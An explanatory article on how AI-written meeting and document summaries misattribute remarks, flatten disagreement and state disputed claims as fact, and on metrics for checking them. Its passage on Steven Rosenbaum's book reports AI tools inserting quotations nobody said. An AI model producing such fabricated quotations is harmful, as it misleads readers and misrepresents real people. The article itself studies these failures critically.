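# Checking AI summaries against the people and events they describe

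## What an AI summary can be checked against

An AI summary is a short account of a longer text or recording, written by a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Companies use them for meetings and interviews, public bodies for consultations, and police departments for incident reports. Many readers see only the summary. According to *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026), meeting assistants from Microsoft, Google and Zoom serve millions of business meetings a day, and organizations increasingly treat their output as an authoritative record. If a summary is wrong, someone may lose a compensation claim or take the blame for a colleague's mistake.

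An AI summary can be checked against four things, which reveal different errors: a summary that a person wrote beforehand, the material the model worked from, the judgement of the people concerned, and the event itself.

### How a language model writes a summary

Language models learn to summarize through training, not from rules that people write. Anthropic (2025), which develops Claude, explains that its models learn their own strategies from large amounts of data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a model usually first processes billions or trillions of examples, and when it makes mistakes, the training procedure adjusts the strength of the connections inside the model. Developers then refine the model, in part with feedback from people on which outputs they prefer.

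A model writes a summary one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, a process that *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) describes formally. The model receives a prompt $x$, which here consists of an instruction to summarize and a transcript. At each step $t$, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, based on the prompt and everything written so far, and the software draws the token $y_t$ from the distribution $p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$. This repeats until a marker ends the text.

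A mechanism called attention gives more weight to the relevant parts of the transcript, which helps the model match each remark to the right name. But the model generates the summary without a separate step for checking who spoke. In a summary of a meeting that Ben and Chloe attended, "Ben said" and "Chloe said" are both fluent ways to begin a sentence. Developers can add a step that checks the finished summary, but they need a standard to check it against.

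### The warehouse example

Take an invented case. Four colleagues meet to discuss an accident in their warehouse. Amara explains, "I skidded into Chloe because the floor was wet." Ben adds, "Signs were out." Chloe disagrees: "There was no sign, and I reported the leak on Monday." Dev replies, "I have no record of a report." A language model receives the transcript and returns three sentences:

> The team agreed that the wet floor caused the accident. Ben said the leak had been reported on Monday. Signs were in place.

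This reads well, and every topic in it did come up at the meeting. All three sentences are faulty all the same.

Only Amara named the wet floor as the cause. Nobody seconded her, and the others went on to argue about signs and a report, so "The team agreed" is a false agreement. This is a case of *flattening*, which means reducing differing accounts to one so that dissent or detail disappears. The sentence about Ben is a *misattribution*, which means crediting a statement, view or act to the wrong person, or to a group that did not share it. Chloe spoke about reporting the leak, and Ben never mentioned it. The false agreement is also a misattribution, because it credits Amara's view to the whole team. "Signs were in place" states a disputed claim as fact. Ben and Chloe disagreed about it, and the sentence names neither of them.

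The summary also omits Chloe's denial, Dev's remark and, oddly, the collision. A reader learns that there was an accident but not that Amara skidded into Chloe. An insurer with only these three sentences would conclude that the company had put signs out and that the whole team blamed the water, and would take questions about the leak to Ben.

*Faithfulness* is how fully the source, the material given to the model to summarize, supports everything in the summary. *Coverage* is how much of what people said, or what happened, appears in the summary. A summary that consisted of "Amara said the floor was wet" would be perfectly faithful but cover almost nothing. Adding Dev's remark to the faulty summary would improve its coverage but would not correct any of its three sentences. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a scheme for classifying errors in dialogue summaries, makes the same distinction. It counts swapped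 speakers as hallucination, the usual word for content the source doesn't support, and missed turns as incompleteness.

Real systems make the same mistakes. Khairy and colleagues asked three OpenAI models questions about 20 meeting transcripts, using a search procedure that focused on the kinds of question most likely to produce errors. Of the 1,049 faulty answers, 16.0% named the wrong speaker and 13.4% presented something as decided or agreed when the discussion had left it open. These percentages don't show how often such errors occur in daily use, because the search targeted failures and the models were answering questions, not writing summaries.

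Outright contradictions are much rarer than unsupported claims. *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (2026) sorted the inaccurate claims in a large set of meeting summaries by type. It labelled 5,619 as lacking support in the benchmark's ground truth (the points it takes as correct), 3,224 as fabricated, and only 114 as contradicting the ground truth. The summaries also left out 2,200 points. A reader who looks only for contradictions between summary and transcript will therefore miss most of the errors. For example, nothing in the warehouse transcript supports "The team agreed", though no single line contradicts it.

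### Four standards of comparison

Researchers have most often compared a model's summary with a *reference summary* that a person wrote beforehand. The usual measure, ROUGE, counts the words and word sequences that the two share. *References Matter* (2025) found that 79% of the recent summarization papers it surveyed used ROUGE. Shared wording is weak evidence that a summary is true. Replacing "Ben" with "Chloe" in the second warehouse sentence corrects the misattribution, yet the two versions share eight of their nine words.

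*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) compared ROUGE scores with annotators' judgments of model summaries of 500 BBC articles. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the single-word version of ROUGE correlated 0.197 with faithfulness to the article and 0.125 with factual truth. One article reported that the Conservative Zac Goldsmith had become his party's candidate for mayor of London. A model's summary called him a UKIP leader named Nigel and said he had won the office. It still scored 45.7 out of 100, compared with 66.7 for an accurate summary.

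Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues (2024) found in *What's under the hood* that, for meetings, the same score fell when a summary left information out (a correlation of −0.40) but barely changed when it credited the wrong person (−0.07). Their summaries came from an older model, but better models do not fix this weakness, because it comes from scoring summaries by counting words.

A reference summary is also only one person's choice of what to include and how to phrase it. When *References Matter* scored human summaries of the same text against one another, the averages on a version of ROUGE that takes word order into account were only about 25 to 29 out of 100. Raters in that work typically gave the models higher marks than the people. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, found the reverse with five newer models and a different set of documents. Raters ranked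 the human summary higher in 66% to 90% of comparisons, and the human versions scored higher on informativeness and faithfulness. This disagreement matters when choosing whether to imitate people or models, but in either case a summary can resemble the reference without being true. For an ordinary warehouse meeting, nobody has written a reference anyway.

Comparing a summary with its *source* is a more direct check. A careful reader with the transcript would find all four faults in the warehouse summary. Software can do part of this checking, for instance with entailment models, which estimate whether one text follows from another.

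A summary can include a true statement that isn't in its source. Maynez and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly added the year 2016 to a story about the mayoral election, although the article did not mention it. Liu and colleagues object that checking only against the source treats useful background the same as pure invention, which puts human writers at a disadvantage because they more often add background on purpose. This objection is fair for news and science, although Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of the additions their systems made to news summaries were erroneous. It has much less force for a private meeting, where an unsupported sentence in the minutes deserves suspicion because a model's general knowledge doesn't include what Chloe said or when the leak began.

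The third standard is the judgement of the *participants*, the people who took part in the conversation or event. Ben would see at once that he had said nothing about Monday, and Chloe would notice that her objection was missing. Participants also know things that a transcript lacks, such as a nod or a sarcastic tone. Interview researchers have long sent transcripts and findings back to their interviewees for correction, which they call member checking. But participants forget things and have interests of their own. If Ben was responsible for the signs, "Signs were in place" will look fine to him.

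That leaves the *event*, the standard most readers care about and the hardest to apply. The accident is over, so anyone checking a summary against it has to rely on evidence, which may be incomplete. The summarizer works from the *record*, such as a recording, a transcript or a set of written comments, and the source may be only part of that record. Investigators can also look at camera footage from the aisle, the maintenance log or the account of a driver who happened to be passing.

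### What people said, what they meant and what happened

When the standards conflict, the right one to use depends on the claim. A *claim* is the smallest statement in a summary that can be true or false by itself, and one sentence may contain several. "The team agreed that the wet floor caused the accident" contains the claims that the floor was wet, that it caused the accident and that four people agreed it did.

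The record settles what a person said. Chloe talked about reporting the leak and Ben didn't, even if they remember it differently a month later. A transcript can contain mistakes, so if someone disputes it, the recording takes precedence.

It is mostly up to a person to settle what they meant. Dev's "I have no record of a report" could mean that Chloe never reported the leak, or only that the log has no entry. A summary that says "Dev denied that anyone had reported the leak" would present the first meaning as the only one, though Dev may have meant the second. Khairy and colleagues found this kind of error more often than any other, with vague or ambiguous wording turned into a confident statement in 27.3% of the faulty answers. Another 4.0% gave a participant the wrong reasons for a position.

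The word "mostly" is there because speakers can't plausibly claim afterwards that their words meant whatever they like. Dev can explain that the remark was only about the log, but can't plausibly say that it confirmed Chloe's story. Silence also has to be interpreted carefully, since the transcript shows that Ben did not voice agreement with Amara about the cause, but only he can say whether he privately shares her view.

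Neither party alone can settle what happened. Chloe can settle what she meant by "reported", but not whether the report reached anyone. She and Dev may both be right if she told a supervisor who never wrote it down. Amara knows that she skidded, and she may well be right that water caused it, but worn soles would have felt much the same. Settling these questions takes evidence from outside the argument, which isn't always available.

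A summarizer can therefore often avoid a claim it cannot check by naming the speaker. "Signs were in place" is a claim about the warehouse floor and cannot be checked against the transcript, whereas "Ben said signs were out; Chloe said there was none" is a claim about the meeting and can be fully checked. A sound summary of the whole discussion might run: "Amara said she skidded into Chloe because the floor was wet. Ben said signs were out. Chloe said there was no sign and that she had reported the leak on Monday; Dev had no record of a report." This is not much longer than the faulty summary. It leaves open whether there was a sign because the evidence does not settle that question.

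### Faithful to the source, wrong about the event

Suppose Chloe had been in hospital on the day of the meeting. The transcript would then contain Ben's "Signs were out" and no objection to it. A summary that said "Signs were in place" would pass most checks against the transcript, but it would be false if Chloe's memory is right. Comparing the summary with the transcript could not expose the error, because Chloe would not have been there to contradict Ben. A summary that is faithful to its source also repeats the source's mistakes and gaps.

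Police software in Utah made a similar mistake. A Heber City sergeant described the case in FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*. The department was testing a program that drafts reports from body-camera footage. The software picked up sound from *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing in the background at a scene, and its draft said an officer had turned into a frog. The transformation was in the source, but it happened in the film, so a check that only looked for matching words in the audio could have missed the error.

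There is more than one version of this event. The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025) reports that Heber City's police chief told the city council the frog report came from the West Jordan department, where his son-in-law works, and that the film was something like *Harry Potter*. There may have been two reports with similar errors, or one story may have changed as people retold it. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) repeated the FOX 13 version. If the chief's account is correct, a faithful summary of the Axios article would still have the wrong town and film.

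## How words end up credited to the wrong person

A faithful summary repeats the mistakes in its source, and software usually produces the transcript behind a meeting summary too. One program turns the sound into words, another works out where each voice starts and stops, and each voice is then given a name. The language model then reads the text, replaces "I" and "we" with names, combines some remarks and omits most. A sentence can be credited to the wrong person at any of these steps, and someone who reads only the summary cannot tell which step caused the error.

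### Hearing the words

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate (WER). They align the software's transcript with one that people have checked, count the substituted, deleted and inserted words ($S$, $D$ and $I$), and divide by $N$, the number of words in the checked transcript:

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

A single wrong word can reverse the meaning of what a speaker said. At the warehouse meeting Chloe said, "There was no sign, and I reported the leak on Monday." If the software transcribes "no sign" as "a sign", it still gets ten of the eleven words right, a word error rate (WER) of about 9%, but Chloe now appears to agree with Ben.

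Real meetings produce far more errors than that. In *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026) tested commercial systems on 129 office meetings recorded with a single device in the room. People talked over one another in about 30% of the speech. The best recognizer, from ElevenLabs, had a WER of 30.4%, which rose to 35.8% when the researchers added background noise. These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because WER also counts it as an error when a transcript puts simultaneous remarks in a different but equally valid order.

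Speech recognizers make many more errors with some accents than with others. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 speech recognizers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of English recordings. In each set, they compared the error rate for a standard accent, American or southern British, with the rate for the accent that had the most errors. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points (for Irish English) to 26 (for Vietnamese English). It narrowed reliably over time in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those it widened again with the latest releases. These gaps are worst cases by design, and most of the recordings are of people reading aloud.

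*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) found smaller gaps among speakers from the Pacific Northwest. Across four commercial systems, the WER averaged 15% for white speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for Yakama (Native American) speakers, and 23% for ChicanX (Mexican American) speakers. IBM's system, however, did equally badly with white and African American speakers. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) found no clear difference by accent in 90 dictated messages. But 16 of the 25 messages with a mostly South Asian accent also had a fan running in the background, so that test cannot separate the effect of accent from that of noise. On balance, if Chloe has an accent that the recognizer handles badly, her objection is more likely than Ben's assurance to be garbled when it reaches the language model.

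### Telling the voices apart

Dividing a recording by speaker is known as diarization. *Speaker Role and Language Diarization for Analyzing Multilingual Interviews for Language Proficiency* (2026) gives the formula for the usual measure, the diarization error rate (DER):

$$\mathrm{DER} = \frac{\text{missed speech} + \text{false alarms} + \text{confusion}}{\text{total speech}}$$

All four quantities are lengths of time. Missed speech is talk the software didn't detect, and a false alarm is other sound it mistook for talk. Confusion is talk it assigned to the wrong speaker, such as an interviewer's question credited to the respondent.

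Suppose the warehouse recording contains 60 seconds of speech. The software misses 3 seconds, mistakes 2 seconds of forklift noise for speech and credits 4 seconds of Chloe's speech to Ben. The DER is 9/60, or 15%. Only 4 of those 9 seconds are credited to the wrong person, but they could contain Chloe's entire objection.

In *Benchmarking Diarization Models* (2025), Lanzendörfer, Grötschla and colleagues tested five systems on 196.6 hours of recordings in five languages. The best, from the company PyannoteAI, had a diarization error rate (DER) of 11.2% overall and 6.6% on English. Missed speech was the largest source of error, mostly in pieces of about a third of a second at the start or end of a speaker's turn. Missing so little speech rarely matters, but a piece that long could contain a short answer such as "no".

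Scores like these depend heavily on the microphone and the scoring rules. Vispute and colleagues measured 25.4% for PyannoteAI's model on their office meetings and 68.9% on recordings of dinner parties. They counted every fraction of a second, whereas Lanzendörfer and colleagues ignored a short interval around each change of speaker. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) reports a DER of 7.6% across seven public meetings but 17% to 22% in one city, Brockton, where the audio was noisier and people talked over one another. Even the human annotators differed by 15.2%, because it is hard to tell exactly where a turn ends when two people are speaking.

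The total DER can also be a poor guide to misattribution. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) reports a DER of 44.7% for recordings from body-worn cameras, but only 7.7 points of that were speech given to the wrong speaker. In *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback*, He, Guan and colleagues (2025) started from a system that labels speakers live during a meeting. Its DER was lower, at 36.3%, but 22.1 points of that were speech given to the wrong speaker, nearly three times as much. The ratio is only rough because the recordings differ and He and colleagues left overlapping speech out of the scoring.

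A measure called cpWER counts errors in both words and speakers. It gathers all the words that the software credited to each voice, matches the voices to the real speakers in the way that gives the fewest errors, and computes the word error rate (WER). A correctly heard word credited to the wrong speaker therefore counts as an error. On the office meetings, ElevenLabs and its competitor Deepgram would have seemed about equally good to someone who checked only the wording, with WERs of 30.4% and 31.7%, but their cpWERs were 33.6% and 55.1%.

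Live speech recognizers tend to split audio at pauses, so quick exchanges, which often have none, are especially likely to be credited to the wrong person. In one research meeting, a person offered to explain some code, a second said only "Yeah", a third asked whether the code was nicely annotated, and the first answered. The software merged all four turns and credited them to the second person.

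The researchers wrote a program to split such merged turns. It compares short stretches of sound with samples of each participant's voice, uses a vote among them to decide who spoke each word, and looks for a dividing point if no speaker has at least 70% of the words. The program reduced speaker confusion from 22.1% to 17.3% of speaking time. In the example, it found one boundary but still credited the offer to the person who had asked about the annotations and the answer to the person who had said "Yeah".

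### Putting names to voices

Diarization alone yields only labels such as "Speaker 2". In a video call, the software can take the name from the account, but Asthana, Hilleli and colleagues warn in *Summaries, Highlights, and Action Items* (2025) that several people who join from one conference room may all be given the same name. Other systems compare each voice with a stored sample, or voiceprint.

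If the software keeps voiceprints from one meeting to the next, mistakes can carry over too. The 129 office meetings had 12 speakers in all, but when Vispute and colleagues connected several companies' transcripts to the same voiceprint service, it counted 14 to 16 people with ElevenLabs' transcripts and 75 with PyannoteAI's. Splitting one person into several scatters that person's statements. Merging two people is worse because it credits one with the other's statements and promises.

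The researchers also tested what happens when voiceprints include two people talking at once, which their own system, ThyVoice, normally prevents. In 20 meetings, the cpWER within each meeting barely changed (42.5% without overlapping speech in the voiceprints, 42.9% with it). But when every person had to keep the same label from meeting to meeting, including overlapping speech raised the error rate from 41.4% to 67.8%. The result favours the researchers' design, but it is easy to explain because a sample of two voices is a poor guide to either one.

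### From "I" to a name, and from a name to "the team"

The language model then retells the transcript in the third person, using speaker names that may be wrong. Asthana and colleagues describe a model that turns Serena's "I will finish this by Friday" into "Serena will finish the slides by Friday." The model takes the name from the speaker label and "the slides" from the surrounding conversation. If the label is wrong, the summary assigns the task and its deadline to a colleague who never agreed to them.

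"We" is harder, because labels don't show who it includes. If Dev had said "We have no record of a report", "we" might have meant the safety office, the company or the four people in the room. The last reading would attribute the denial to Chloe too, even though she made the report.

A language model can also compensate for some mistakes in words and speakers when it writes a summary, according to *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), a review of two transcription competitions. If a transcript credits "I skidded into Chloe" to Chloe, a capable model can tell that something is wrong. "There was no sign" offers no such clue, and disputed statements are often like this because either side could have made them.

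Older research shows how common errors were in meeting summaries, but not how many were misattributions. Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp (2024), in *What's Wrong?*, released QMSum Mistake, a set of 200 summaries of business, academic and parliamentary meetings by models that are now obsolete. Of these, 169 contained errors and 31 were error-free controls. Annotators looked for nine types of error: redundancy, incoherence, poor language, partial omission, total omission, coreference, hallucination, wrong structure and irrelevance. They counted misattribution under coreference, along with unclear references and missing names. In one summary, the "Industrial Designer introduced the group as the project manager". The annotators found eight of the nine error types in that summary, including coreference.

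*DIAL-SUMMER* divides these errors into finer categories. Its annotators checked 192 Llama-written summaries of chats between a person and an AI assistant. Of these, 24% contained at least one error from a group made up mainly of swapped speakers and turns told in the wrong order, and 20.8% presented something a speaker had said as plain fact, as in "Signs were in place". The chats had only two speakers, labeled "Human" and "Assistant", and no speech recognizer was involved. In a meeting of four people, a model has many more chances to credit words to the wrong speaker.

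Other models were only moderately good at spotting the swaps. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 70.8% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 72.9% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. These scores are lower than the accuracy of at least 90% that Kirstein and colleagues found in 2024 when GPT-4 Turbo identified coreference errors, but the two studies measured performance differently. Kirstein and colleagues used plain accuracy, which can be high for a model that reports an error in nearly every summary if most summaries contain one. *DIAL-SUMMER* gives equal weight to summaries with and without the error. Older summarizers also made clumsier mistakes, which were probably easier to notice.

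Correct speaker labels do not stop a summary from falsely reporting agreement, as in "The team agreed", because the model adds that error after reading the labels. A summary has to be short, and a plural subject is the shortest way to combine several remarks on one topic. "The team discussed the wet floor" would have been accurate.

### What employees noticed in their own recaps

The people in a meeting can notice errors that an outside annotator would miss. Asthana and colleagues asked seven Microsoft employees to judge automatic recaps of their own recent meetings. Each person saw and could edit two versions, a short list of key points and tasks and a longer recap in chapters.

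Four of the seven found their names paired with the wrong pronoun, and this happened more often with non-Western names. Some considered it a minor slip, but others felt uncomfortable or excluded. A wrong pronoun is a small misattribution that can lead to a larger one. If a summary calls Chloe "he", a reader may take the next "he" to mean Ben.

The key points also left out details. One employee's group had discussed at length what to do for a paper and decided to use a smaller dataset, but none of that discussion appeared. Others could not tell from a key point who had made a decision or why. The list let them open up to three remarks before and after each point, but three people still asked for the full transcript or a link to the video. When using the chapters, five people opened the underlying discussion to see details such as who had said what.

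A study of seven technically minded employees at one company cannot show how often such errors occur, and its recaps came from small models that are far weaker than current ones. But the wish to see the original words does not depend on the model. Better recaps may even make readers more likely to forget to check the original, because fluent mistakes are less noticeable.

### Quotations that nobody said

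This happened to the author Steven Rosenbaum, whose book about AI, *The Future of Truth*, came out in May 2026. Five days after publication, a *New York Times* reporter asked for the source of a quotation from an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Two days later, the newspaper reported on its front page that the book contained quotes made up by AI. In his *Fortune* article *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) counts 26 quotations that did not hold up when checked. One credited the technology journalist Kara Swisher with something she never said.

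The book had gone through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Rosenbaum had used AI to organize research, summarize documents and refine language, and believes it "fixed" some quotations during editing. Rosenbaum's explanation may not cover every case, but it fits how language models work, since a model that rewrites a page for style also produces new text inside the quotation marks. According to Rosenbaum, the editors caught dead links and quotations without a source but missed some errors that read smoothly.

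An invented quotation does more harm than a loose paraphrase because readers expect the words in quotation marks to be exactly what the speaker said. Rosenbaum replaced the Swisher quotation in the new edition and confirmed the new one with Swisher by text message. When a quotation is credited to an anonymous researcher, readers have nobody to ask whether it is accurate.

### Timestamps, labels and asking the person

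The employees in the Microsoft study wanted a way back to the recording, and a summary can provide one by attaching a short quotation and its timestamp to each claim. Software can then check that the quoted words appear in the transcript at that point, which would expose an invented quotation from a recorded interview. Someone still has to listen to the audio to catch a wrong name, because the transcript contains the same wrong name. A missing timestamp can also reveal an error. For the claim that four people agreed about the wet floor, a tool that required a timestamp for each person would find only one.

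Naming the speaker of every claim is only as reliable as the diarization, and a wrong label can do more damage than none. Vispute and colleagues point out that a missing word makes a record less complete, whereas a misattributed one can attach a commitment to the wrong person. The software could leave out speech it is unsure about, but in their 20-meeting test, leaving out overlapping speech produced a cpWER of 55.4%, compared with 34.4% when the software separated the voices. People often interrupt when they disagree, so the missing speech may well include objections.

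Sometimes it is enough to identify a speaker by role. In the Brockton meetings, software identified speakers' roles with 90.8% accuracy despite the poor diarization, because it took a majority vote over several clips of each speaker. It may therefore be safe to write "a resident said" even when it isn't safe to name the resident. The warehouse summary needs names because the dispute is about what Ben and Chloe each said.

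The person named can often say quickly whether the words are theirs. A system built by He and colleagues shows participants a running summary and lets them correct it aloud, for instance by saying that Rosa, not Sara, mentioned a risk. The software then changes the transcript and stores the corrected passage as a new voice sample. Together with the splitting program, these corrections cut the share of speaking time credited to the wrong person from 22.1% to 10.4%. Most of the gain came from the new voice samples, which prevented later mistakes.

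In that experiment, however, a language model with access to the true transcript made the corrections, while real participants have only their memories. In a small trial, three of the researchers used a simpler version. They made 13 corrections, which took up 7.8% of the meeting time, and the software recognized 9 of them as corrections. It often failed to recognize non-English names, which makes it hard to tell the software who really spoke. The people whose words the software garbles most may therefore also have the most trouble correcting it.

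It also matters who gets to see the summary. If it credits Chloe's remark to Ben, he can delete the remark without knowing who made it. If the summary doesn't name Chloe and the software asks only the people named to check it, she won't be asked.

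## Automatic checks of a summary against its source

Software can compare a summary with the whole transcript without asking anyone, so the summary doesn't need to name Chloe. The software usually returns a score between 0 and 1. The score depends heavily on the method, so the warehouse summary can get 0, 0.2 or 0.6.

### Comparing sentences

An entailment model gives separate probabilities that one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. Developers train such models mostly on pairs of single sentences, and they do poorly on long documents. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a short article and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence the article doesn't support. When the model received both texts whole, it put the probability that the article supported the summary at 0.91.

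Their solution is to compare every sentence of the source with every sentence of the summary. Let $E_{ij}$ be the estimated probability that source sentence $i$ supports summary sentence $j$. For each of the $N$ summary sentences, the software keeps only the best score, and then it takes the average:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max_{i} E_{ij}$$

In the example, the best scores were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67. An editor can tell from the separate scores which sentence to check, but may miss it if shown only the average. If a summary had nineteen sentences at 0.98 and one at 0.04, its average would still be 0.93.

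Keeping only the best score also hides disagreement. The summary sentence "Signs were in place" would score high because Ben said, "Signs were out." Chloe's "There was no sign" contradicts it, but her line has a low entailment score, so the software discards it, as it would any number of similar denials.

Laban and colleagues also trained a version that uses all the entailment scores for a sentence, sorted into 50 bins, instead of only the highest. It scored 74.4%, where guessing scores 50%, and beat earlier methods by five points. All six test sets came from news articles. In its standard form, this version wouldn't help Chloe much either, because it uses only entailment scores, which don't distinguish a flat denial from an unrelated remark.

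Researchers still use entailment scores. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) scored 1,800 summaries of clinical trials that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had written for doctors, patients and insurers. Giving the models related research abstracts raised the average entailment score by 0.0125. With so many summaries, a gain that small can be statistically significant, but a patient can't use it to judge whether a particular summary is safe to rely on. One annotator also read 51 of the original summaries and rated unsupported claims the worst problem, with an average mark of 1.55 out of 3.

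### Answering the same questions from both texts

If a summary is faithful, a question about its content should have the same answer in the source. In *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) turned this idea into a score called QAGS. The software picks out names and noun phrases in the summary, and one model writes questions that have them as answers. A second model answers the 20 most probable questions twice, once from the source and once from the summary. The score is the average similarity of the two answers:

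$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} D\left(a_k^{\text{source}},\, a_k^{\text{summary}}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of questions, and $D$ measures how many words the two answers share, from 0 for none to 1 for identical answers.

This method can catch the misattribution in the warehouse summary. If the software picks out "Ben", it will generate a question like "Who said the leak had been reported on Monday?" The answer is Ben in the summary and Chloe in the transcript, so the similarity is 0. But if the software picks out "Monday" and generates a question about when the leak was reported, the answer is the same in both texts and the sentence gets the highest score. The number of questions therefore matters. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, QAGS had a correlation with human judgements of 0.42 with 5 questions, 0.55 with 20 and 0.58 with 50.

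The best word-counting measure in that test reached only 0.30. On a second set of summaries, which were one sentence long and reworded the news article more freely, QAGS fell to 0.17 and the best word-counting measure to 0.13. These lower scores may partly reflect the human judgments used for comparison, because the annotators agreed with one another less on the second set.

Checking for a false agreement also requires a rule for questions the source can't answer. For example, a summary may answer "Who agreed that the wet floor caused the accident?" with "the team" when the transcript contains no answer. In *QAFactEval*, Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) score such questions zero and discard badly formed questions that even the summary can't answer. They tested different models for each step and improved on earlier question-based scores by 14% on average. Combining questions with entailment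 worked better still, which makes sense because the two methods make different mistakes.

Neither would reliably flag "Signs were in place". Only a question about who disagreed would expose the dispute, and software that takes its questions from the summary has no basis for generating one. *QuestEval* (2021) also takes questions from the source and tries to answer them from the summary, which measures coverage. Fabbri and colleagues deliberately left this step out because a combined score doesn't show whether a summary is false or merely incomplete.

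### Counting supported claims

A sentence can be partly true. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. They therefore split a text into its claims and check each one separately. If $A$ is the set of claims in a text and $C$ is the source, the score is

$$f = \frac{\text{number of claims in } A \text{ that } C \text{ supports}}{\text{number of claims in } A}$$

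The warehouse summary contains five claims. Suppose first that the checker looks for any transcript line that supports a claim, no matter who said it. Then suppose it also rejects any claim that another participant disputes.

| Claim | Supporting line | Any speaker will do | Nobody may dispute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team agreed on the cause | None | No | No |
| The wet floor caused the accident | Amara's | Yes | Yes |
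| The leak was reported on Monday | Chloe's | Yes | No, Dev has no record of it |
| Ben said so | None | No | No |
| Signs were in place | Ben's | Yes | No, Chloe says there was none |
| **Score** | | **3/5 = 0.6** | **1/5 = 0.2** |

The higher score measures how much of the summary somebody said, and the lower one measures how much of it nobody disputed. The lower score depends on what Dev meant. If "I have no record of a report" is only about the log, it doesn't dispute Chloe's claim, and the score rises to 0.4. The only claim that is undisputed under both readings, that the wet floor caused the accident, is still just Amara's opinion.

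Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind their formula: nobody can reasonably debate whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the source does not contradict or repeat itself. They tested the method on biographies checked against Wikipedia because these fit the assumptions fairly well. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps all three assumptions, none of which holds for an argument about an accident.

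Treating all claims as equal makes the score easy to inflate. If the warehouse summary also listed the four people present, it would gain four true claims and its score would rise from 0.6 to 7/9, or 0.78, without any of its faults being fixed. The score also depends on how the software splits sentences. "Ben said the leak had been reported on Monday" could count as one false claim instead of one true and one false, which would lower the score to 2/4, or 0.5. The single claim is closer to what the sentence means, because a writer can report that Ben said something without claiming that it's true.

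A summary avoids much of this trouble if it attributes every claim to its speaker. It can then score 1.0 without anyone having to decide whether there was a sign.

Checking claims one by one is slow. According to *MiniCheck* (2024), *FActScore*'s biographies were only 110 to 150 words long but contained 26 to 41 claims each, so comparing each claim with five documents took 130 to 205 checks per biography. *MiniCheck* introduced a small model that checks a whole sentence at a time, about as accurately as GPT-4 and at a four-hundredth of the cost. To train it, the researchers had GPT-4 write documents in which two sentences together supported a claim, then made versions that left out one of the two. This trained the model to look for both.

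Conversations often require this. In an interview that *MiniCheck* uses as an example, Lin says airlines will blame things outside their control, such as weather and labour problems. Trippler answers, "Weather, I understand," but won't accept labour problems as an excuse. According to one summary, experts disagreed with the airlines about both. To see that this is wrong about the weather, a checker has to connect Trippler's short reply to what Lin said before it. The summary also uses "experts" for the one person who disagrees in the quoted passage, much as the warehouse summary uses "the team" for Amara.

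When there are several source documents, the method accepts a sentence if any of them supports it. That is reasonable for a search engine that has found five articles on a topic. But if a company stored each witness's statement as a separate file, Ben's statement would be enough to confirm the sentence about the signs, and Chloe's would never count against it.

### Letting a language model judge

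An LLM judge is a large language model that a developer prompts to grade another model's output. The prompt contains the source, the summary and instructions. In *LLM-ReSum*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask the judge to rate clarity, accuracy, coverage and overall quality from 1 to 5, and to explain each rating in a sentence or two. They also have several models judge the same summary, and combine the results by averaging, by majority vote or by having another model weigh the explanations.

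One study compared such judges and 14 automatic measures with human ratings of over 1,500 summaries. The judges agreed with people much more closely than ROUGE and other word counts did. Some of those counts gave higher scores to summaries that people liked less. However, the judges' advantage was clearest for linguistic quality, and a well-written summary can still attribute something to the wrong person.

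Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about hotel advertisements. They asked people to check short promotional lines against a description of the hotel. Counting how many words of a line appeared in the description gave a correlation of 0.63 with the human verdicts. A recent entailment model had a correlation of 0.67, and an older one 0.08. When asked to mark the errors, GPT-4o marked far too many, often for nonsensical reasons, and o3-mini marked far too few.

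The two results are compatible. If a one-line advertisement mentions a view of the Hudson River and the source describes a hotel in Dubai, the word "Hudson" reveals the mistake. But nearly every word of a false sentence may occur somewhere in a long report. The warehouse transcript contains Ben's name, the leak and Monday, so a sentence that combines them wrongly would still score well on a word count. Marking the exact words that are wrong is also harder than giving a mark out of five, and the hotel study's judges are now old models.

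The human annotations in that study were not a very reliable standard either. Only 24% of the crowd workers who marked errors passed both attention checks, and company experts who reviewed a sample of the marked passages found no error in slightly more than half.

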